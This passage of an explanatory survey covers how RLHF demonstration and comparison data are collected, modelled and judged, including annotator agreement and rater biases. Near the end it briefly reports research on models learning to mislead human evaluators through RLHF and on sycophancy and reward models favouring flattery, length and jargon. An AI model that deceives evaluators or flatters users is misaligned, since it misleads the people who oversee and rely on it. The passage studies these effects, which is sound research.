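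The last idea was that reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did, but they also predicted held-out comparisons of the familiar kind better. The separate reward model was the most accurate on this test and the reward function implicit in DPO was the least accurate, although both started from the same network and trained on the same comparisons. This leaves open why the same network should learn one form of reward more easily than the other.

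### The generation-verification gap

The remaining explanation is that recognising a good answer can be a simpler function to learn than producing one. In a maze, for example, a network that recognises solutions only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a network that produces them has to know which way to turn in every cell. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Swamy and colleagues relate it to P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

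Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If the rule behind people's preferences is simple, a reward model can learn it from a limited number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only for a language model that does well under that rule. DPO searches among all language models, including many that match the comparisons but don't follow any simple rule. Its implicit reward is also harder to learn because it is a sum over tokens. After "I was so sorry to hear about your" in a condolence note, the model must already have a value for each possible next word that reflects everything likely to follow, whereas a separate reward model only has to score the finished note.

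A further theorem shows that DPO would find the same solution as the online route if its search were restricted to models that are optimal for simple rewards. The only known convenient way to impose that restriction is to fit a reward model first.

The researchers looked for evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They had a language model write several summaries and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters chose about equally well, while using a larger model to write the summaries improved the result.

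*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also reports experiments that remove the gap in difficulty between judging and writing, which should also remove the advantage of online training. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which leaves little to plan, and the advantage shrank, with online training at 23.2% and offline at 21.9%. The second replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it, so judging is no easier than writing. Online training scored 0.352 and offline 0.354.

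Both results fit the hypothesis, but so do other explanations. A reward model that never sees the reference summaries is probably a poor judge of ROUGE-L, so it wouldn't help whether or not judging is easier than writing. In the two-word test, GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, ranked them, wrote the reference answers and judged the results, so the length of the summaries wasn't the only change. The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will disappear with unlimited data and grow on long tasks that need planning. The experiments didn't use enough data to test the first prediction, and they didn't test the second. The hypothesis is the best explanation of the six, but the experiments covered only one kind of task and small models.

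### What this leaves for judgements

Swamy and colleagues were comparing two ways of using judgements, not testing whether judgements are better than demonstrations. Their model trained only on demonstrations did much worse than the others, but the others were trained on the same demonstrations plus 93,000 comparisons.

If the generation-verification gap is real, it is a reason to learn a reward model, which developers can also do from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, they look for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is the best available, then train a model to maximise it. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which this improved on plain imitation. But turning demonstrations into comparisons isn't enough by itself. The SPIN method treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues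 prove that, in a simplified version of SPIN, the average weight update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

The gap also exists in people, who can often judge an answer they couldn't have written. The hypothesis above is instead about how much data a network needs. Most annotators can write a decent condolence note, so the human gap is small there, but a network might still need fewer examples to learn to recognise good notes than to learn to write them. The reverse is true of ROUGE-L, because a person with the reference summary can score an answer quickly, but a network without the summary can't learn to.

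The data processing inequality applies only to comparisons that developers have already collected. Annotators add information when they judge the model's newest answers, which may be why Christiano and colleagues got better results when people kept judging throughout training.

### Better, but by how much?

A comparison records which answer won but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the gap from how often people agree: if 73% of annotators prefer the warmer note, the gap is 1. The model therefore treats agreement as a measure of importance. Suppose every annotator prefers the version of a note without a misplaced comma, but only 73% prefer the version that offers practical help. The model then fits a larger gap for the comma correction (an infinite one, because agreement is complete), even if the people who want the offer care about it far more.

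Zhao and colleagues prove that the missing information can hurt a model's performance even when the data are perfect. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed collection of m strategies for answering requests. Post-training only changes which strategy the model uses for which request. The model can't distinguish between all requests, so it has to use the same strategy for many different ones. The annotator can compare the answers from any two strategies on any request, as often as asked, and always identifies the better one. The aim is to maximize average quality over all requests.

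In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, the model can't tell three requests apart, so it has to choose a single strategy for all three.

| Strategy | Quality on request 1 | Quality on request 2 | Quality on request 3 | Total quality | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Specialised | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |

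The points come from a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a strategy two points for coming first on a request and one for coming second. Earlier research showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule, so it chooses the direct strategy even though the careful one has the highest total quality. If the careful strategy's qualities were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, every comparison would have the same result as before, but the direct strategy would be the right choice. A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because no method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish the two situations.

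The general theorem covers every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns only from comparisons. When there are far more possible requests than strategies or internal representations, some measure of quality always exists for which

(average quality of the best model that post-training could reach) / (average quality of the model it does reach) ≥ c√m

where c is a constant. With 100 strategies, √m is 10, so the loss can be large.

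Earlier work shows that the missing sizes can be recovered from annotators' inconsistency, as the Bradley-Terry model does, if the chance of preferring an answer depends on quality in exactly the exponential form given above. Zhao and colleagues show that this fails under another version of the model, in which an answer of quality u₁ beats one of quality u₂ with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂). Multiplying every quality on one request by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons don't reveal that the request matters ten times as much. The worst-case loss then grows in proportion to m itself. Nobody can check from the choices alone that annotators follow the exponential form.

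These are worst cases. The theorem guarantees that a bad measure of quality exists, not that people's actual preferences resemble it, and it assumes that post-training never creates a new strategy. To find a realistic case, Zhao and colleagues looked at backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a problem and reconsiders. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. Each choice is reasonable on its own, because the backtracking wasn't needed for that question, but together the choices would train the model out of a habit that helps on harder questions. The experiment was small and had no human annotators.

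In theory, the remedy requires fairly little extra data. If annotators also give numerical scores, in a number proportional to log² m, an algorithm can keep the loss below a constant factor however many strategies there are. Some developers already collect information about the strength of preferences. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes an eight-point scale for early versions of Claude, on which annotators marked how much better one answer was than the other. But he reports that almost everyone reduces such scales to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards this information.

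### Preferences that go in circles

Giving each answer a single score also assumes that preferences form a consistent order. Suppose three annotators rank a warm, a brief and a formal condolence note from best to worst. The first ranks them warm, brief, formal; the second brief, formal, warm; and the third formal, warm, brief. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer warm to brief, two prefer brief to formal, and two prefer formal to warm. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives the notes equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split is always two to one.

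The usual justification for a single score is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, including that they never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then a single number for each option can represent those preferences. Lambert argues that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences change during labelling, depend on how the question is framed and combine many qualities. Arrow's impossibility theorem also shows that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. How much this matters for a given task depends on how often annotators really disagree, which is worth measuring.

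Swamy and colleagues suggest models that take two answers and predict which one wins, without scoring each one separately. Such a model can represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It still can't identify a best answer among the three, because each loses to another.

### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what a reward model learns when the formula doesn't fit the data. They first show when it does fit. Suppose that, for each prompt, the preferred answer comes from one pool and the rejected answer comes independently from another. The Bradley-Terry model then describes the comparisons exactly, and the score of an answer is

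r(x, y) = log( how often y appears among preferred answers / how often y appears among rejected answers )

An answer that is twice as common among the winners as among the losers has a score of log 2, or about 0.69.

Real comparisons can break this condition. If an annotator deletes the invented mother from the model's condolence note and submits the result as the preferred answer, that answer depends closely on the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may not fit when answers are edited this way.

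When the formula doesn't fit, training still finds the set of scores whose predictions are closest to the true preferences, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which answers the developer chose to compare. Collecting more of the same comparisons doesn't correct the error. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the formula fitted and 6.6 points when it didn't.

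Even when the formula fits, the choice of comparisons still matters. A reward model learns most easily when the true gaps between answers are large and the comparisons cover the kinds of differences it will later have to judge. Pukdee and colleagues call this coverage "connectivity". They fitted simple reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following questions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was 82% accurate. A model trained on SHP, which had the best coverage but smaller gaps, reached 78%, and two trained on datasets that emphasise safety reached 74% and 75%. Another reward model labelled the better answer in each test comparison, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

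## How demonstrations and judgements are collected

To collect demonstrations or comparisons, a developer has to find prompts, recruit annotators, explain to them what a good answer is and check their work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT.

### Writing demonstrations

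The researchers first needed prompts. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so the researchers asked annotators to write prompts as well as answers. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, some combined an instruction with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. In early 2021, OpenAI released a model trained on this material, and the requests that customers sent it through a test website then became the main source of prompts. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and filtered out personal information.

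About 40 annotators wrote the demonstrations and made the judgements. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them about 75% of the time and whose writing scores averaged 6 out of 7. They also asked which topics and cultural groups candidates could judge sensitive speech about.

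The training set had demonstrations for 12,725 prompts, and annotators wrote 11,295 of those prompts. These counts overstate the amount of separate writing, because when an annotator wrote one instruction with several worked examples, the team turned it into several training items by treating each example in turn as the answer to predict. Most demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for annotators' own prompts and 39 tokens, or roughly 30 words, for customers' prompts.

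The researchers told annotators to work out what the user wanted and skip prompts that were too unclear. The published excerpt of the instructions describes a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples of each. One rule is that an answer shouldn't assume facts missing from the prompt, so a reply to an email shouldn't invent a prior engagement. An annotator who followed this rule would mark down a condolence note for mentioning a mother who wasn't in the prompt, and perhaps also for promising to cover the colleague's shifts.

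However, the excerpt comes from the final evaluation of the models, in which annotators usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. When collecting the training data, the researchers had instead told them to put helpfulness first.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's candidate annotators had to pass four tests. The first three covered grammar and writing, sensitive topics, and agreement with the team's own preferences on 31 questions, and the last required at least six written answers. Reviewers then read the annotators' work and approved an answer if it followed the prompt, fitted the conversation, contained no language errors and broke no safety rules. They sent back anything that needed major changes but could correct small faults themselves, so some of the finished demonstrations were partly the reviewers' writing.

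Smaller organisations can buy demonstrations too. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released a set of demonstrations called No Robots. In his 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert recalls that his team at Hugging Face commissioned the set in the same way that large laboratories commissioned theirs.

### Ranking several answers at once

To collect judgements for InstructGPT, the researchers sampled four to nine answers to each prompt, mostly from models they had trained on demonstrations. Annotators gave each answer a score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed.

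Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Each answer can be paired with K − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Four answers give six comparisons, and nine give 36.

Ranking nine answers is much quicker than judging 36 separate pairs, but it provides less information. Once an annotator has put the answers in order, the eight comparisons between neighbours imply the other 28. A ranking also can't record circular preferences, so an annotator who has them must contradict at least one of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. Processing all the comparisons for one prompt together solved the problem.

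The reward model's training set covered 33,207 prompts. Each prompt had 6 to 36 comparisons, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million before the researchers dropped the ties. To save money, they had only one annotator judge most comparisons.

### Choosing between two answers

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators chatted with an Anthropic model and asked it for help with any task that could be done in text. At each turn they saw two answers, marked which one they preferred and how strongly, and continued the conversation from the one they chose. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not fine-tune the model on demonstrations first.

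The researchers mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and hoped that the variety of people would make up for the lack of strict checks. But early in the project, about 20 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, produced roughly 80% of the data. The team chose which annotators to keep by reading what they wrote in the conversations, not by how well their choices agreed with the team's own. It assumed that people who write well also judge well.

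In a separate set of conversations, annotators tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful of the two answers. The conversation then continued from that answer, so it tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have annotators choose the better answer instead.

For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from two versions of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness. They also marked the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Touvron and colleagues used pairs mainly to cover more prompts. InstructGPT may have had nearly as many comparisons, but they came from far fewer rankings.

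Lambert considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best public examples of human comparisons released along with the collection method. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 samples, up from 9,125 in HelpSteer2-Preference. The prompts come from real people's conversations with chatbots, and the answers from 17 models. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software engineering experience to judge code. They could check facts on the web but couldn't use language models.

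| Project | Annotators | Answers shown | How they recorded a preference | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | 4 to 9 | Full ranking, ties allowed | 33,207 prompts |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers | 2 | Graded choice, no tie | About 162,000 comparisons |
| Llama 2 | People who passed four tests | 2 | Choice with four grades, no tie | 1,418,091 comparisons |
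| HelpSteer3-Preference | More than 6,400 | 2 | Six-step scale, no tie | 40,476 samples |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because each HelpSteer3 sample combines several people's verdicts. The team kept the three verdicts that agreed most and discarded the sample if even those were more than two points apart. Wang and colleagues reason that such disagreement means the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. Where the task was too subjective, the filter removes the cases on which people differ most, so the published set probably makes human preferences look more uniform than they are.

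### The annotator's own prompt

In the Anthropic and Llama 2 projects, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers. In the HelpSteer project, and for most InstructGPT comparisons, annotators judged answers to a stranger's prompt. Ouyang and colleagues warn that an annotator who sees only the text of a request may misunderstand what the user meant. For instance, an annotator judging a condolence note to a colleague can't know whether the sender and the colleague are close friends.

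People who judge answers to their own prompts know what they meant, but they may reward answers that flatter or agree with them. In *Preference Data*, Lambert lists this as an open question and credits Schulman with inspiring it. Having different people write the prompts and judge the answers would make long conversations impractical, because somebody has to reply to the model in real time.

### What the grades add

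Most developers discard annotators' grades before training, but Meta's team used them. They subtracted a margin m from the gap between the two scores in the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m )

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". When the annotator saw a big difference between two answers, the reward model then had to score them further apart to reach the same loss. Accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%. It rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the "significantly better" pairs and fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on the "unsure" pairs.

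This is a small gain, but accuracy counts every comparison equally, so it can't show whether grades help with the choices that matter most.

The grades also seem to depend on who supplies the annotators. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators most often called one answer "better", while those from Translated, a language-services company, more often gave verdicts close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its annotators to choose clearly. But Translated's annotators judged only the non-English prompts, which may have been easier and so produced answers of more similar quality.

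### Votes from users

Developers can also collect judgements from people using a product. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers side by side and asks which is better. Arena, a public site for comparing models, does the same and lets users declare a tie. Many products instead put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. The usual reward model loss requires comparisons between answers, so it doesn't apply to these votes, but other training methods can use them.

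These votes come from users with real needs, but the users have no training or instructions and may have little reason to read both answers carefully. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT answers that were almost the same, so a choice between them would be weak evidence of quality. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company trains on these votes or uses them only to decide which model to release.

### Why Meta stopped buying demonstrations

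The Llama 2 team started with public collections containing millions of demonstrations, many of them poor or repetitive. The model improved noticeably when the team replaced these with a few thousand carefully written ones. The team stopped after 27,540 demonstrations and then collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration.

The change came after the researchers checked 180 examples, comparing annotators' answers with those of the model they had fine-tuned on demonstrations. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good. They concluded that annotators' time would be better spent on judging.

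Touvron and colleagues write that many of them at first favoured demonstrations, because each one provides more information, and distrusted reinforcement learning as unstable. They give three reasons for changing their minds. First, reinforcement learning proved effective for the time and money it took. Second, annotators' writing varies a lot, and a model trained on it also learns to imitate the worst of it, whereas people are "arguably" more consistent when they compare answers. Third, they argue that demonstrations limit a model to the level of the best writers, while people can recognise answers that are better than any they could write.

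The check supports part of this argument. If the model already writes about as well as the annotators, more demonstrations of the same quality will probably add little. But 180 examples is a small sample, and the researchers don't say how often the model's answer was better. They also report that different vendors' data led to markedly different results, so better writers might have kept demonstrations useful for longer. They don't give prices for either kind of data, so the 51 to 1 ratio of items collected doesn't show how they divided their budget.

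The team also kept training the model by imitation while using comparisons. Through most of the project, it had the model write several answers to each prompt, picked the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on it. The team thus used the annotators' comparisons to select demonstrations that the model had written. To teach the model about dates, such as how long ago an event happened, the team collected 1,000 demonstrations.

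### Comparisons go out of date

Comparisons are most useful while the model still writes answers like the ones annotators judged. For example, an early model might often invent relatives in its condolence notes until RLHF corrects this. The improved model may then start writing five paragraphs where three sentences would do. If the old comparisons contain few notes that long, the reward model has little basis for scoring the new ones.

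Meta's team therefore collected new comparisons on the latest model before each round of training. It collected them in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and worked faster. As the model improved, annotators chose "negligibly better/unsure" much more often because both answers were good. The team also asked for progressively harder prompts to keep the task informative.

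Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons from them, in addition to about 140,000 from earlier models. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected new comparisons and demonstrations in each of six rounds. Some comparisons also included an edited answer, which ranked above both originals. Such an edit is part judgement and part demonstration, and it creates the dependence between answers that, according to Pukdee and colleagues, can make the Bradley-Terry formula a poor fit.

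Old comparisons aren't necessarily harmful. The Llama 2 team also had about 1.5 million public comparisons, mostly of text unrelated to its own models, and kept some in the training mixture because it saw no loss of accuracy. But Lambert cites research which found that comparisons of a model's own answers are very important for effective RLHF. A fixed public set such as HelpSteer3, with answers from models popular in August 2024, can't provide those for a new model.

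Demonstrations stay useful longer than judgements because they don't depend on the model's own answers. A developer can often reuse good ones for the next model, unless somebody has matched them to one particular model's knowledge.

### What the work costs

Developers rarely publish a price per demonstration or comparison, but according to Lambert, a small contract for comparisons costs about $500,000 and runs for around six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The early batches serve largely to work out misunderstandings, and the buyer discards much of the data. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

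If the six deliveries are equal and the buyer discards the first two, each usable comparison costs one and a half times its nominal price. The loss is greater if the buyer's training software isn't ready, because the comparisons may be out of date by the time the team can use them. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a finished model. Buyers also have to reserve specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal action. Demonstration contracts involve less time pressure because the data doesn't depend on the current model.

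Choosing between two answers with a quick click takes less work than writing a demonstration, but a carefully documented comparison may not. The average HelpSteer3 sample contains a conversation of about 2,600 characters and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, or roughly a thousand words of reading. The project's guidelines also required each annotator to rate both answers on five scales, justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, and explain the final preference in another 10 to 50. Each annotator therefore had to write at least 110 words per sample, compared with about 30 for a typical InstructGPT demonstration on a customer's prompt.

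Developers can make comparisons without annotators for some requirements that a program can check. Lambert gives the example of a prompt with an added instruction to write only in lower case. The developer runs the prompt once with the instruction and once without it, and a program marks the lower-case answer as the better one.

There is similarly little information about annotators' pay. Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI sets rates by project, skill and local cost of living, and that Translated ensures active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage, but the paper gives no figures. In OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT annotators, 17 of the 19 who replied agreed that their pay was fair, but those who replied were fewer than half of the team, and they were answering the client they worked for. Bai and colleagues raised their rates after annotators pointed out that one version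 of the model responded more slowly, which cut the earnings of people paid by the task.

Demand for specialists has continued as models have improved. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring them, even though these companies had the strongest models to use as judges. Lambert writes that, apart from making comparisons, people now mainly write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Neither gives figures for the amount of this work.

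According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with all its human comparisons and a full account of how they were collected. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is also unknown. OpenAI published the full InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. Without both the instructions and the data, outsiders can't check whether annotators followed their instructions, or whether a problem in a model's behavior came from those instructions or from training.

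## How reliable human judgements of vague tasks are

In the projects and studies below, two annotators comparing two answers to an ordinary chatbot request preferred the same one between about 60% and 80% of the time. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, they would have agreed 50% of the time.

### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group, who took no screening test and supplied no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The first group's screening favoured people who agreed with the researchers, but it doesn't seem to have made them agree more with each other. On an earlier project, researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

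Bai and colleagues found lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. They measured it on only about 320 comparisons and suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

Annotators could agree 73% of the time because every pair of answers divides them 84 to 16, or because they agree completely on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. In the first case, a reward model that always picks the majority's favourite would be right 84% of the time. In the second, no model could do better than 73%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of annotators in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. They therefore had plenty of room for improvement in the first case, but were close to the highest possible accuracy in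 the second. Telling the two cases apart would require many judgements of the same pair, and OpenAI had a single annotator judge most comparisons.

Agreement also depends on how researchers ask. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with two students on each pair. The students could also say that they preferred neither answer. They gave the same verdict 59% of the time and chose opposite answers 19% of the time. With three options, chance agreement is lower than 50%. The students chose the first answer 43% of the time, the second 37% and neither 20%, so random verdicts in those proportions would match about 36% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

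κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Dsouza and Kovatchev got 0.40 using a version that counts opposite choices as a larger disagreement than a choice paired with "neither".

The same students also rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. Preferences worked out from these ratings had a kappa of 0.38, almost the same as for direct comparisons. This is evidence against the common view, shared by the Llama 2 team, that people are more consistent when they compare. A student's preference within a pair matched across the two formats only 60% of the time. The sets of ambiguous pairs from the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter, so most of the ambiguity did not come from the answers themselves. The students had deliberately general instructions and weren't professional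 annotators, who might be more consistent.

### Answers that somebody could check

People sometimes agree no more about facts than about taste. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) marked summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. On a measure that corrects for chance, as kappa does, their agreement was 0.94 on whether the model had refused to answer but only 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. Checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal.

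The researchers also showed some crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad impression seems to lower an answer's marks on every criterion.

Even people who are trying to find the right answer often can't in the time they have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was correct. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the evaluators also saw a model's choice and its argument for that choice. They were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Computer science and engineering students with ten minutes to test a short program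 misjudged 31% of programs. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts in both tasks. A program with an answer key could check either task, but an annotator without the key or the time is in much the same position as with a vague task.

Comparisons with experts are rarer. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves and found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had. Agreement among the crowdworkers could not have revealed this, because workers who all miss the same error still agree with each other.

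### What to do with a split vote

Suppose three of five annotators prefer a warm condolence note and two prefer a formal one. Whether the two dissenting votes are mistakes depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community prefers. Or they may have their own authority to decide, as representatives of the public.

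| Role of the annotators | What the 3–2 vote means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Some annotators misread what the designers want | Use the majority's choice, or overrule it; drop annotators who diverge too often |
| Evidence about a fact | The majority is probably right | Use the majority's choice; recruit people with expertise |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | About 60% of people prefer the warm note | Keep the 60/40 split; recruit a representative group |
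| Authority | The group has decided | Follow a fair rule, usually majority vote, even if the designers disagree |

The case for trusting a majority on facts comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32%. Adding annotators helps only when they are better than chance, and it helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes.

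Coyne argues that inter-annotator agreement is a sensible quality check when annotators are extending the designers' judgement or reporting facts, but not when they represent a population, because a representative group should disagree. A filter like HelpSteer3's, which removes samples with widely spread verdicts, is therefore suitable for the first two roles but harmful when annotators represent a population. Developers who reduce five votes to one label before training also lose the split, which the Bradley-Terry model could have used.

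Different questions call for different roles. Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone mainly to its designers, treat a medication dose as a matter of factual evidence, consult community standards about offensive words, and give a representative group authority over politically controversial answers. Developers often don't tell annotators which role they have. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, but the instructions didn't specify whose standard to apply. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may explain some of the disagreement between annotators. Lambert still lists as an open question whether disagreement is noise or signal.

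### Confident tone

Annotators might share a tendency to trust whatever sounds confident. Hosking and colleagues tested for this bias by giving models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers also checked the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

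The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. That correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since good answers may deserve to sound confident. The comparison with the researchers' expert labels is stronger evidence, but its main weakness is that the same researchers proposed the hypothesis.

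The paper gives only preliminary evidence that this bias reaches trained models. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large number of human comparisons, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality scores, but the models also differed in many other ways.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these labels. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward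 model.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer annotators preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Users are often right, so a label such as "matches the user's beliefs" doesn't separate flattery from accuracy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model label how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this to three datasets: the Anthropic comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

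| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the difference was 14.5 points in the Anthropic data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, which are a better test of flattery, the difference was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, −2.3 in Community Alignment and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena.

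The Arena figure is worrying because those voters were real users judging answers to their own prompts, the group that Lambert and Schulman suspected might reward flattery. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison can't show that the results differ because Arena voters wrote their own prompts. The comparison is still evidence against the claim that people in general prefer to be flattered.

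### Length, lists and jargon

A reward model can also be more biased than the people it learned from. To separate the models' bias from people's, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then had each result rewritten to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models also judged the pairs.

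On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of one of these features (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were clearly more likely to score it higher (+0.36). The models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time and the list-like version higher 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed least often on lists, and disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

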